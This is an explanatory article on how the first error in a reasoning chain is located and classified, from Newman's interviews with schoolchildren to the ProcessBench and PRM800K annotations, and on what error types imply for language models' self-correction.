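# The first error in a reasoning chain: how it is classified and what it means for self-correction

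## What a first error is and how its kinds differ

A reasoning chain is the written sequence of steps a person or language model produces on the way to an answer. When the answer is wrong, an earlier step is usually wrong too. The first error is the earliest step that is wrong given the problem and the correct steps before it. The error type is the kind of mistake in that step, such as a misread question or a slip in multiplication. The study of such errors is older than language models. In the 1970s, Anne Newman interviewed schoolchildren and sorted their wrong answers by the stage at which the child went wrong.

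AI researchers can use the location of first errors to train process reward models, which score each step of a chain and not only the final answer. Knowing how chains fail may also help researchers predict which failures a model can repair when it reviews its own work. This repair is called self-correction, and it is intrinsic when the model gets no outside feedback, such as a calculator's output or a person telling it that the answer was wrong.

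### One problem, four wrong answers

Tickets to a show cost $12, and children pay half. What do two adults and three children pay in total? The adults pay 2 × $12 = $24 and the children pay 3 × $6 = $18, for a total of $42. The four chains below fail to reach this total. In the version of the problem used for the last chain, the price appears only in a photograph of a price board.

| What went wrong | The chain | Answer | First error | Error type |
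|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults and children swapped | (1) Three adults: 3 × 12 = 36. (2) Two children: 2 × 6 = 12. (3) 36 + 12 = 48. | $48 | Step 1 | Misreading |
| Whole bill halved | (1) Five tickets at full price: 5 × 12 = 60. (2) Children pay half: 60 ÷ 2 = 30. | $30 | Step 2 | Wrong setup |
| Bad multiplication | (1) 2 × 12 = 24. (2) 3 × 6 = 16. (3) 24 + 16 = 40. | $40 | Step 2 | Calculation slip |
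| Price board misread | (1) The board shows $17. (2) 2 × 17 = 34. (3) 3 × 8.50 = 25.50. (4) 34 + 25.50 = 59.50. | $59.50 | Step 1 | Misperceived image |

The first error can come after the first step. Two of these chains open with a true statement and go wrong later. Some experiments deliberately make the first step the first error. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), for example, puts an incorrect opening step into a model's own reasoning and has the model continue from there.

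If each solver rechecks only the arithmetic, three of the four will find no mistake, because 36 + 12 is 48, half of 60 is 30, and 34 + 25.50 is 59.50. The check catches only 3 × 6 = 16. To catch the swap, the solver has to go back to the question and count the adults again. Rereading may not help the solver who halved the bill, because that solver had the right numbers and the right discount but applied it to the wrong people.

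A model that looks at the price board a second time may well misread the price as $17 again. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) tracked which elements vision models misread from one episode to the next. Two sizes of Qwen3-VL misread the same elements again far more often than they would have if their errors were independent and occurred at the same rate, even with some randomness in the sampling. The margin was much smaller for InternVL3-8B, a model from another family, and fell short of the paper's preset 20-point threshold.

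The psychologist James Reason, in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, divides errors differently, into slips, where the action departs from a sound plan, and mistakes, where the plan itself is wrong. Writing 16 for 3 × 6 is a slip, while halving the whole bill is a mistake even if the division is correct. But Reason also counts misidentified signals as slips, such as a train driver taking red for green. This puts the misread board in the same category as the bad multiplication, although redoing the sums catches only the multiplication error.

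People who check their work do find calculation errors, but the evidence that they are especially good at finding them is weaker than it looks. In *Detection of errors in statistical problem solving*, Allwood and Montgomery (1982) had people think aloud while solving two statistics problems. They detected 25 of their 56 errors, and about half of the 25 were computational. Computational errors were therefore easier to catch than other errors only if they made up less than about half of the 56. People most often noticed an error because a value was extreme, and none of the four wrong ticket totals is extreme. They eliminated nine errors when instructed to check the preceding part of their work, but they tended to follow those instructions by rote.

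### What counts as a step, and what counts as wrong

*TRACES* (2026) finds no agreed definition of a reasoning step in the literature and lists four ways to divide a chain into steps: by token or sentence, by paragraph, at special markers that the model produces as it writes, or by asking a model to divide it. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports that most researchers split chains at blank lines. It splits only where a blank line follows the end of a sentence, so that code and long derivations stay in one piece. It objects to using a strong model to divide the chain because the divisions change from one run to the next and the model may alter the text.

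How a solution is divided into steps affects which step contains the first error. If the solver who wrote 3 × 6 = 16 had put both multiplications in one paragraph, the error would be in step 1 instead of step 2, even with the same wording.

In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) labelled 237 model-written solutions to hard physics questions, using an unusually full set of rules for what makes a step wrong. They define the first error as the earliest numbered step that asserts something untrue, whether it misstates the problem, gets the physics or mathematics wrong, or misreports an earlier part of the solution. Trying an approach and dropping it is not an error, but a false statement made along the way is. A plausible claim without a proof is not an error either. A step's consequences don't affect whether it counts as an error. In the example that annotators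 received, a body is released from height R, but step 2 gives the height as 2R, and the solution uses 2R consistently from then on. Step 2 is the first error, even though a separate mistake in step 7 determines the number in the answer.

Yeadon and colleagues chose this rule so that annotators would not also have to judge which error did the damage, a less reliable judgement. Under this rule, a first error may not affect the result. In 24 of the 237 solutions, the final answer was right even though the reasoning contained an error. In eight of these, the error was part of an exploration or the model repaired it before concluding. In seven it was a side claim, in another seven it was a numerical or algebraic error too small to change the requested conclusion, and in the remaining two it left a real hole in the argument.

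*InT* (2026) uses a stricter notion, the first critical error. An error is critical if it derails the current line of reasoning and no later step corrects or disputes it. For example, a solver might write 3 × 6 = 16, correct it to 18, and make no other errors. Under the earliest-false-claim rule, the multiplication is the first error, but it isn't a critical error because the solver corrected it. The difference matters when counting the errors a model can fix on a second pass, because the looser rule includes errors the model already fixed on the first.

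Even with careful rules, annotators often disagree about where the first error occurs. In the pilot for the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 93% of the time on whether the final answer was right, but only 43% of the time on the exact step of the first error (64% if a neighbouring step counts). Annotators in the pilot also labelled the type of error. About three quarters of those labels fell into two categories, and Yeadon and colleagues dropped the question from the main study.

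The step where an error enters, its origin, may come before the step where it becomes visible, its exposure. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, describe this gap using two tests for each step: whether the problem and the preceding steps support it, and whether it gives a valid basis for the next step. A checker who reads forwards applies only the first test. Suppose the photographed board also lists the child's fare, and the solver who misread the adult price as $17 correctly copies the child's fare as $6. A checker who has the text of the problem but not the photograph accepts $17, then rejects $6, the only correct price in the chain, because it is not half of $17. Wang and colleagues therefore use such a clash to start a search that can lead back to earlier steps. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) similarly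 prompts the model to identify the originating step and not just the symptom. The size of the gap depends on the checker, though, since one who has the photograph can see that $17 is wrong as soon as it appears.

### Why annotators stop there

Annotators commonly mark the first error and don't judge the steps after it, because those steps can be hard to label. The last line of the swapped chain, 36 + 12 = 48, is correct addition but gives the wrong total for what this family pays, so two careful annotators could reasonably label it differently. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of mathematics solutions in which experts marked the first wrong step, gives this ambiguity as the reason for stopping there: once a solver has x = 2 where it should be 3, valid algebra on the wrong x is neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

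Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, avoid the ambiguity by labelling beginnings of chains instead of single steps. The beginning ending at step t gets a 0 if it contains no error and a 1 otherwise. A longer beginning still contains any earlier error, so the labels never go back from 1 to 0, and the first 1 marks the first error. The chain with the bad multiplication gets 0, 1, 1. The basic scheme covers only chains that never backtrack, so a chain with "no, 18" in it needs extra handling.

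In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI stopped labelling at the first mistake for more practical reasons. They were comparing reward models trained on step labels with reward models trained on final answers alone. For a correct solution, both kinds of label carry the same information. For an incorrect one, the step labels add only the location of the first mistake, and labelling later steps would have given the step-trained models a larger information advantage. Stopping there also kept the human effort similar, since people judging a solution without an answer key have to look for its first mistake anyway. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) goes further and deletes every step after the first incorrect one from its dataset.

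Some researchers think stopping at the first error discards too much. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) links each step to the earlier steps it relies on, then separates native errors, which are wrong in themselves, from accumulation errors, which are valid steps on a false premise. In the $40 chain, 3 × 6 = 16 is a native error and 24 + 16 = 40 is an accumulation error. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about sound recordings, marks a later step as wrong if it uses an earlier error to move the argument forward, and gives it the type of the original error where possible. By that convention, the final addition in the swapped chain is a propagated misreading, not an arithmetic error. Stopping at the first error is cruder but simplifies the statistics, because each failed chain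 counts once, under one type.

### Detecting, locating, correcting

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) splits self-correction into three parts. Detection is judging that a chain contains an error. Localisation is naming the step where the first error occurs. Correction is producing a right answer after a wrong one. The solver with $40 might sense that the total is wrong but be unable to say which step caused it, or might find the error in 3 × 6 = 16 but replace it with another wrong product.

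The solver might also reach $42 without noticing the error. A model asked to look again can simply solve the problem from scratch and get 3 × 6 = 18 this time. A correct second answer therefore shows that the error was corrected, but not that the model detected or located it. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, suggest that a second pass can work by checking an answer against explicit constraints, reworking the reasoning, or offering a second opinion among plausible answers. Some of their results look much more like replacing an answer than repairing it. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its initial clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

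The overall correction rate splits up by error type. Take all the chains that ended in a wrong answer and sort them by the type t of their first error. Let p(t) be the share of these chains with type t, and r(t) the rate at which the second pass corrects that type. The share of wrong answers that become right is then

R = Σ p(t) · r(t)

with the sum running over all types. This is bookkeeping and not a theory, and it holds whenever each failed chain has exactly one label. The numbers in the following table are invented. Models A and B have the same r(t) for every type and differ only in the errors they make.

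| Error type | r(t), both models | p(t), model A | p(t) · r(t), model A | p(t), model B | p(t) · r(t), model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misreading | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Wrong setup | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Calculation slip | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Misperceived image | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 1.00 | R = 0.43 | 1.00 | R = 0.31 |

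Model A corrects 43% of its wrong answers and model B corrects 31%, although B corrects each type of error at the same rate as A. If B's correction rate for wrong setups rose from 20% to 44%, its overall correction rate (R) would also be 43%, even though its mix of errors would still be quite different from A's.

Measured correction rates differ by error type. *CyberCorrect* (2026), a system that guesses an error's type and tailors its correction prompt to it, fixed 78.3% of arithmetic errors, 65.0% of logic gaps and 54.2% of premise errors. However, its labels can be wrong. In its own worked example, a store takes 20% off and then another 15% off the reduced price, and the model adds the two and answers 35% instead of 32%. The sum is correct, but the model should not have added the discounts. The error is similar to the one in the halved bill, yet the system's detector labelled it arithmetic.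 Counting its repair as an arithmetic fix raises r(t) for a type of error that the model did not make.

R also leaves out the right answers that a second pass spoils. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, write the accuracy after self-correction as

Acc₂ = Acc₁ · CL + (1 − Acc₁) · CS

where Acc₁ is the accuracy before, CL is the share of right answers that the model keeps, and CS is the share of wrong answers that it fixes, which is R under another name. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, GPT-4 Turbo began at 93.6%, kept 96.8% of its right answers, fixed 23.9% of its wrong ones, and ended lower, at 92.1%. It had few wrong answers to fix and many right ones to lose. Stav and colleagues found much the same balance in Claude Haiku 4.5 on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a reasoning benchmark. The model fixed about a fifth of its wrong answers, and its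 accuracy still slipped from 35.0% to 34.5%.

Two claims about first errors depend on these quantities, and nine cases, from Newman's interviews to experiments from 2026, test them. The first claim is that the first error decides whether correction succeeds. This requires r(t) to vary considerably with the type of the first error, or the correction rate to vary considerably with its position in the chain, even among problems of equal difficulty. Otherwise a model may fail to fix its wrong setups only because they occur on problems it can't solve anyway. The second claim is that the mix of error types, p(t), shows which ability limits a model's self-correction. But p(t) describes the errors before the second pass begins. A model with many wrong setups may be poor at fixing them or quite good at it, and finding out which requires measuring r(t) for that model, with labels that annotators can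 agree on.

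## Newman's interviews with schoolchildren

Anne Newman, a lecturer in reading education, developed her procedure in Melbourne in the mid-1970s for short written problems that take one mathematical step. She assumed that a pupil has to complete five stages in a fixed order: read the problem, understand it, turn it into suitable mathematics, carry out the mathematics, and write the answer in an acceptable form. An interviewer asks the pupil to retry a question they got wrong, without help. The interviewer then makes five requests, one for each stage, and assigns the error to the first stage at which the pupil fails. *Analyzing Children's Errors on Written Mathematical Tasks* (Clements, 1980) gives the requests and illustrates the stages with mistakes from Clements's and Newman's case studies.

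| Stage | Interviewer's request | A pupil who failed there |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | "Please read the question to me" (the pupil may skip unknown words) | Read "fifty-six minus forty" as "fifty-six minutes forty", added, and answered 96 hours |
| Comprehension | "Tell me what the question is asking you to do" | Asked for the bedtime of a boy who goes to bed 15 minutes after ten to nine, answered "15" |
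| Transformation | "Tell me how you are going to find the answer" | Shared 24 lollies among 12 children by multiplying 12 by 12, and gave each child 144 |
| Process skills | "Show me what to do to get the answer" (the pupil describes the work aloud) | Used a faulty method and got $1.93 change from $2.00 instead of 93 cents |
| Encoding | "Now write down the answer to the question" | Wrote "93" instead of "93 cents" |

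Ellerton and Clements (1996) point out in *Newman Error Analysis* that reading here means only decoding, or sounding out the words and symbols. The solver who swapped the adults and children in the ticket problem could probably read it aloud without a mistake, so Newman's scheme would classify that error as one of comprehension. Halving the whole bill would be a transformation error, and writing 3 × 6 = 16 would be a process error. *Improving Mathematical Reasoning Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2026) divides language models' errors into similar groups: problem understanding, concept knowledge, arithmetic and algebraic manipulation, and logic.

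Newman's stages are not steps in a written chain, though. The pupil with the lollies multiplied 12 by 12 correctly, so a marker who saw only that line would find no error. The pupil went wrong earlier, in choosing what to do, and may have written nothing at that point.

### Why practice in arithmetic may not help

Newman called the sequence a hierarchy because a pupil who fails at any stage can't reach the right answer except by luck. A pupil who misunderstands a question may subtract correctly and still get it wrong, and more subtraction practice won't fix that error. In *Implications of Newman Research for the Issue of What Is Basic*, Ellerton and Clements (1992) use this argument against remedial programmes that mostly drill standard methods of calculation. In *Investigating Errors of Beginning Mathematicians*, Watson (1980) gives the example of two children who both get their multiplication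 sums wrong, Johnny because he miscounts on his fingers and Susie because she reads × as +. Their teacher may well explain multiplication again to both.

Clements interviewed two grade 8 boys, John and Charles, who each scored 22 out of 36 on the same test. Charles made six process errors and eight careless ones. John made two reading errors, four comprehension errors, four transformation errors, three process errors and one careless error. Arithmetic practice targets process errors, which made up six of Charles's 14 errors but only three of John's.

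A teacher can see from the first failure what to fix, but fixing it may not be enough. Newman's interviewers didn't check whether a pupil who failed at comprehension could have managed the later stages, so that pupil may also need arithmetic practice.

Results from a ten-week programme for struggling pupils in New South Wales are consistent with this. White (2010), in *Counting On in the Middle Years*, reports the stage that 945 pupils reached on one word problem before and after the programme. The share stuck at comprehension or transformation fell from 67% to 52%, but the share who solved the problem rose only from 3% to 9%. The share who stopped at process skills doubled, from 12% to 24%. Many pupils apparently got past the earlier stages but then failed at process skills. White reports no comparison group, so the programme may not have caused the change.

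A little experimental evidence suggests that teachers can improve children's transformation skills. Clements describes a study by Chamberlain and Munro, who formed 26 matched pairs of children with difficulties at this stage and gave one child in each pair ten hours of training over ten weeks. The trained children did significantly better on word problems afterwards. A year later they were still slightly ahead, but the difference was no longer statistically significant.

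### How many errors came before the arithmetic

In 1976 Newman gave a 40-question test to 917 grade 6 pupils in 19 Melbourne schools. She and a group of trainee mathematics teachers then interviewed 124 of the lowest scorers, aged 11 to 13, for about two hours each. The trainees had four hours' training in the technique. Clements later collected errors from 542 pupils in grades 5 to 7, usually interviewing whole classes, and from 184 grade 7 pupils in a separate study. Ellerton and Clements compared 206 Year 7 pupils in Malaysia and Australia, who took Malay or English versions of a 24-question test.

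The table gives the percentage of errors in each category. The last column combines carelessness with lack of motivation, except in the Malaysian and Australian study, which has a single "careless" category for unknown causes.

| Pupils | Errors | Reading | Comprehension | Transformation | Process skills | Encoding | Careless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newman: 124 low achievers, grade 6 | 3,002 | 13 | 22 | 12 | 26 | 2 | 25 |
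| Clements: 55, grade 5 | 637 | 8 | 14 | 27 | 27 | 2 | 22 |
| Clements: 207, grade 6 | 2,499 | 5 | 8 | 25 | 32 | 2 | 28 |
| Clements: 280, grade 7 | 2,022 | 2 | 9 | 27 | 26 | 1 | 35 |
| Clements: 92 low achievers, grade 7 | 1,437 | 8 | 16 | 28 | 24 | 3 | 21 |
| Clements: 92 average achievers, grade 7 | 544 | 3 | 6 | 28 | 23 | 2 | 38 |
| Ellerton and Clements: 145, Year 7, Malaysia | 1,463 | 3 | 25 | 46 | 3 | 5 | 18 |
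| Ellerton and Clements: 61, Year 7, Australia | 493 | 1 | 12 | 44 | 14 | 4 | 24 |

Ellerton and Clements say that about 70% of all errors in their comparison were comprehension, transformation or careless errors, but in their detailed figures these three categories add up to 89% in Malaysia and 80% in Australia. Comprehension and transformation alone come to 71% and 56%, or about two thirds of the errors in the two countries together, so the 70% fits those two categories better. White (2009), in *A Revaluation of Newman's Error Analysis*, also gives a figure of 70%, for 6,595 of the errors in Clements's article, but he includes reading errors. Without them, the three categories account for 65% of the errors made by Clements's 542 pupils and 59% of those made by Newman's.

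Adding careless errors to the total also obscures how often pupils went wrong before they reached the arithmetic, which is the more useful finding. Reading, comprehension and transformation errors together make up 47% of the errors in Newman's study and 40% among Clements's 542 pupils, but 74% in Malaysia. The share can be much lower among older pupils. Ellerton and Clements cite a Melbourne study by Clarkson in which only about 15% of first errors in grades 10 and 11 came before the process stage.

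These percentages depend on the questions as well as the pupils. Newman judged that only 16 of her 40 questions required transformation. On those 16, a quarter of the errors first occurred at that stage, about twice the share for the whole test. Ellerton and Clements found even larger differences between single questions. One asked how many boys there are in a room of 20 children with four more girls than boys. Transformation errors made up 78% of the Malaysian pupils' errors on it and 86% of the Australians', and neither group made any process errors. When the same Australian pupils worked out 940 − 586, 35% of their errors were process errors and none were transformation errors. A test with more subtraction sums would make calculation seem a bigger difficulty for these pupils, although their abilities were the same.

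The shares can also mislead when two groups make different numbers of errors. Careless errors made up 38% of all errors by Clements's average achievers and 21% of those by the same number of low achievers. But the average achievers made fewer careless errors, 206 against 306. Their share was higher because they made far fewer errors of other kinds.

### Carelessness

One pupil in Clements's examples wrote 83 cents for the change from $2.00. When the interviewer asked how she got it, she immediately said it should be 93. Clements calls this a careless error, but says the label only means that nobody knows why she made it. Newman kept carelessness and lack of motivation outside the five stages because either can occur at any stage. She also had a separate category for badly worded questions, which are the test writer's fault. For example, one boy said he would give each child one lolly and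 keep twelve, which the question allowed.

In Newman's interviews, the pupils repeated more than 70% of their original errors. If a pupil got the question right this time, the interviewer still went through the five requests to find out whether carelessness or lack of motivation had caused the original error. Watson writes that, in practice, Newman and Clements assumed the cause was one of these two.

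If every error that disappears on the second attempt counts as careless or unmotivated, the correction rate for the other five categories is zero by definition. It would then be circular to conclude from these figures that careless errors are easy to correct and comprehension errors are hard.

Watson rejected the assumption after interviewing 15 children aged between six and a half and seven and a half. They had given 126 wrong or missing answers on a 16-question test, and in the interview they got 36 of those questions right. By Newman's rule, 32% of the test errors would have counted as careless or unmotivated. But Watson had often seen children change their method from one attempt to the next, or halfway through a problem. In 51 cases, a child gave a different wrong answer in the interview from the one in the test. A boy called Joe answered 6 to 3 × 4 in the test and 7 in the interview.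 He explained in the interview that the question told him to add, which doesn't account for his test answer of 6.

Watson therefore classified only the errors that children made in front of him, and four of those 90 were careless. He avoided guessing what went wrong on the original test, but this left the 36 corrected answers without an error type. Those answers could show what kinds of mistake children can fix on a second attempt.

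### Problems with many steps

Newman designed the hierarchy for one-step problems, where you can tell from an error's type roughly when it happened. In a longer problem, the solver has to identify several subproblems, put them in order and solve each one. Casey pointed out in 1978 that a solver may go back to the question in the middle of a long calculation. The solver could misread it then, so a reading error can come after several correct calculations.

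Casey, a mathematics teacher, revised the hierarchy to allow for this. He let solvers return to earlier stages and divided transformation into choosing a strategy and choosing the skills to carry it out. He also moved the wording of the question into the hierarchy and renamed the categories outside it "known block" and "unknown block". The second, which includes carelessness, is a more candid name for an error with no known cause. The revised hierarchy was harder to use. The flow chart for classifying errors on one of his questions, which gave the price of three tyres and asked for the price of five, filled six pages.

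Casey also changed the interview. After recording the first failure, as Newman's interviewers did, Casey's helped the pupil past it and let the pupil carry on. Clements gives some of the results for 120 grade 7 pupils at one school, where 38% of wrong answers involved three or more errors. Correcting only the first error would not have been enough in those cases, at least on Casey's many-step problems. This counts against a strong form of the claim that the first error decides whether correction succeeds, although some of the later errors might not have occurred if the pupil had started well.

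Casey's percentages aren't comparable with Newman's, because one wrong answer could add several errors to his count. Only 3.8% of the errors he counted were in reading or comprehending the question, while 41.3% were in selecting a strategy or skills.

### What an interview adds to the written work

Clements thought that inferring a child's thinking from written answers alone was little more than guesswork. In his example, a child is asked what time it was 115 minutes before 1.00 p.m. and writes 11.55. The child may have changed 115 minutes into an hour and 55 minutes, gone back an hour to 12.00, and then used the 55 as the minutes of an earlier time. But there are many other ways to arrive at 11.55.

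Clements's own guess about John, the boy with 14 mixed errors, was wrong. John had to put three fractions in order of size, and his written answer suggested a common misconception, that a larger denominator always makes a smaller fraction. In the interview, John read two-fifths as "two-five" and said he had no idea what it meant and had guessed. Clements classified this as a comprehension error. He judged that the misreading hadn't stopped John from understanding what the question asked, but another interviewer might have classified it as a reading error.

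An interview can also show that a pupil who answered correctly understands little of the mathematics. Clements and Ellerton (1995), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Pencil-and-Paper Tests for School Mathematics*, interviewed 65 Year 8 pupils about their right and wrong answers to 16 questions. On the short-answer questions, 15.2% of responses were wrong even though the interviewers judged that the pupil fully understood the mathematics, and 4.4% were right although the pupil had no understanding of it. When multiple-choice questions were included, about a quarter of all responses misrepresented what the pupil understood.

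The interviewer still sees a second attempt, made in a quiet room with an adult asking questions. The interview can establish whether a pupil can now read the question, explain it and choose a method. Joe's two answers to 3 × 4 show why it can't always establish what the pupil did the first time.

Researchers have also applied Newman's categories to written work alone. In *Difficulties in solving context-based PISA mathematics tasks*, Wijaya, van den Heuvel-Panhuizen and colleagues (2014) classified the errors of 362 Indonesian pupils aged 14 to 18. They dropped the reading category, had no category for carelessness, and could not classify about 8% of the wrong answers. Two coders agreed well on a random 22% of the wrong answers, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) between 0.72 and 0.89 depending on the category. But such agreement shows only that coders interpret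 the same writing the same way. Two coders reading John's written answer might well have agreed that he had the misconception about denominators, which Clements himself suspected before he spoke to John.

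## ProcessBench: getting experts to agree on the first wrong step

Newman's interviewers could ask pupils to explain their reasoning, but people who label a language model's solution have only the written steps, so they look for the first wrong one by reading. OpenAI had people do this for PRM800K, the dataset that accompanied *Let's Verify Step by Step* in 2023. It has about 800,000 labels for individual steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems from the MATH dataset.

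At first, labellers judged several continuations at each step of a solution, and the solution continued from one of the good ones. Lightman and colleagues found this cumbersome, and these labels make up only about 5% of the dataset. For the rest, labellers read a complete solution and stopped at the first step they marked as negative.

A negative label doesn't always mean an error. The instructions reserved the other two labels, positive and neutral, for steps that were correct, reasonable and easy to verify. The first negative step could therefore be a correct one that rushed through a long calculation.

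To join the main phase, each labeller had to match the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. Lightman and colleagues kept testing labellers during the work and removed those whose quality slipped too far. These checks show that labellers could follow the researchers' labelling on selected solutions, but not how often two labellers would pick the same step in an ordinary solution.

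The solutions weren't typical either, because Lightman and colleagues mostly chose wrong answers that their current reward model rated highly, since labels on those were more useful for training it. The errors in PRM800K are therefore unusually convincing, and their mix of types may differ from what the model normally produces. PRM800K is also awkward as a test of localisation. In most of its test data, a flawed solution stops at the first error, so a model could find the error just by naming the last step. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions that could serve as a test.

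### Building ProcessBench

Zheng and colleagues, at Alibaba's Qwen team, released ProcessBench in December 2024 to provide a larger and harder test. It has 3,400 solutions: 400 to school word problems from GSM8K, and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two sets contain olympiad-level problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families, ranging from 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, wrote the solutions. The team deliberately balanced each of the four parts so that exactly half of its solutions reach the right final answer. The number of flawed solutions is therefore a poor measure of how often these models fail.

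The twelve models divided their solutions into steps very differently. Some put a blank line after almost every sentence, while others wrote long paragraphs that each held several pieces of reasoning. Zheng and colleagues removed all the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new ones so that each step would hold one complete piece of reasoning. Qwen altered the wording in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and the researchers dropped any solution whose final answer changed.

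The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an entrance examination, but they were slower and less accurate when they weren't sure how to solve a problem themselves. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions and told them to check the model's steps one by one. Lightman and colleagues had withheld reference solutions so that labellers wouldn't favour one method. Annotators who have just read a standard proof may be too quick to fault an unusual one, but without one they may miss the error.

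Annotators could count four broad kinds of mistake as an error: mathematical, logical, conceptual, and missing conditions or justifications. They didn't have to record which kind they had found, because Zheng and colleagues considered it intractable to sort errors by kind.

### The agreement rule and its cost

Three annotators labelled each solution. If they all named the same step, or all found no error, Zheng and colleagues accepted that label. Otherwise they added a fourth annotator, and if necessary a fifth, until three labels matched. They discarded a solution if no three of the five labels matched, for example when two annotators chose step 3, two chose step 4 and one chose step 6. They also discarded the under 1% of solutions that had a wrong final answer but in which the annotators found no error. In total, they discarded about 30% of the solutions.

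| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions kept | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Solutions with an error | 207 | 594 | 661 | 759 |
| Average number of steps, solutions with an error | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.9 | 8.6 |
| First three annotators agreed, solutions with an error | 66.7% | 59.4% | 52.8% | 47.8% |
| First three annotators agreed, solutions without an error | 95.9% | 91.9% | 85.0% | 80.1% |
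| Right final answers with a wrong step | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |

Experts agreed much more readily that a solution had no errors than on which step of a flawed solution was the first wrong one. This is partly because experts who find no error all give the same answer, while those who find one may pick different steps.

The agreement figures cover only the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. The first three annotators agreed immediately on about 66% of these 3,400 solutions. If Zheng and colleagues discarded 30% of everything the annotators labelled, immediate agreement falls to about 46% of the original solutions. In the pilot of the physics study, pairs of annotators agreed 43% of the time.

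Zheng and colleagues report no agreement coefficient, such as kappa, but chance probably explains little of the agreement. Three people choosing at random among nine steps and "no error" would all agree 1% of the time. Real annotators concentrate on the suspicious steps, which makes chance agreement more likely, though probably still well below 47.8%.

Discarding the disputed solutions makes the remaining labels more reliable, but it also changes which errors are left. As an invented example, suppose that half of all errors are clear and half are subtle. Each annotator finds the right step 90% of the time for a clear error and 50% of the time for a subtle one, and three annotators never pick the same wrong step. With up to five annotators, three will agree on 99% of the clear errors but only 50% of the subtle ones. Subtle errors then make up a third of the finished set instead of half.

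Zheng and colleagues acknowledge a related bias, that the discarded solutions may come from the hardest problems. The rule can also favour some errors over others on the same problem. Annotators can easily agree that a step containing 3 × 6 = 16 is wrong. But if a proof uses a claim without justifying it, one annotator may blame the step that states the claim and another the step that relies on it. The rule is more likely to discard solutions with such errors, so a model's score on ProcessBench probably overstates how well it would locate errors in general. The size of this effect is unknown because the annotators didn't label error types.

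Three annotators can agree on a label and still be wrong, for instance if they all overlook the same subtle error in an early step. Zheng and colleagues warn that some labels may be inaccurate, particularly on the olympiad problems.

### Right answers that contain a wrong step

Only seven of the 200 solutions with right answers on GSM8K contained an error, but 259 of the 500 on Omni-MATH did. All twelve models that wrote solutions made such errors more often on harder problems, and none stood out as much worse than the others. Some of these solutions may have been incomplete rather than false, since ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error. Some of the 259 would probably have passed under the physics study's more lenient rule on unproved claims.

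Across all four parts, 521 of the 2,221 flawed solutions, or almost a quarter, ended in the right answer. A study that measures self-correction by counting answers that change from wrong to right leaves these solutions out. Zheng and colleagues point out a similar weakness in training a model on final answers alone, which rewards solutions like these as much as sound ones.

### Where the first errors fell

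A large share of first errors came in the first four steps on GSM8K and MATH, and between the second and sixth steps on the two olympiad sets. The flawed GSM8K solutions average only 5.3 steps, so the first four steps are most of the solution, and this pattern doesn't mean that models are worst at opening a solution.

First errors also tend to come early even if every step is equally likely to be wrong. If each step has a 20% chance of being wrong, the first error falls on step 1 in 20% of solutions. It falls on step 2 in 16%, because step 1 has to be right, and on step 3 in 12.8%. To show that early steps are especially error-prone, researchers would have to compare the number of first errors at each step with the number of solutions still correct up to that point.

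### Scoring a model's search for the error

A model tested on ProcessBench has to name the first wrong step or report that there is none. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) distinguishes three ways to fail: accepting a flawed solution, naming the wrong step in it, and rejecting a correct solution. The benchmark's F1 score combines them. If a is the share of flawed solutions in which the model names exactly the right step, and c is the share of correct solutions that it accepts, then

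F1 = 2ac / (a + c)

ProcessBench's F1 score is the harmonic mean of a model's accuracy on solutions with errors and its accuracy on correct solutions, so it is low if either is low. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct accepted every correct solution but found only 15.5% of the errors. Its ordinary average would be 57.8, but its F1 is 26.8. This score isn't comparable to the more common F1 in machine learning, which combines precision and recall. A model that misses the right step by one gets no more credit than a model that reports no error, even though the experts often disagreed about the step.

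When ProcessBench came out, OpenAI's o1-mini had the highest average F1, 87.9, against 61.9 for GPT-4o. Reward models did worse. Math-Shepherd, which learned to score a step by how often a model continuing from it reached the right answer, got 31.5. A reward model that Zheng and colleagues trained on the human labels in PRM800K got 56.5, though other differences between the two reward models may explain part of the gap.

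Researchers were still using ProcessBench in 2026, mainly to compare reward models. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026), a model trained with a new method beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on the MATH part. But Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, released in January 2025, still had the best overall result in the comparison, which the paper attributes to that model's additional large-scale training on step labels.

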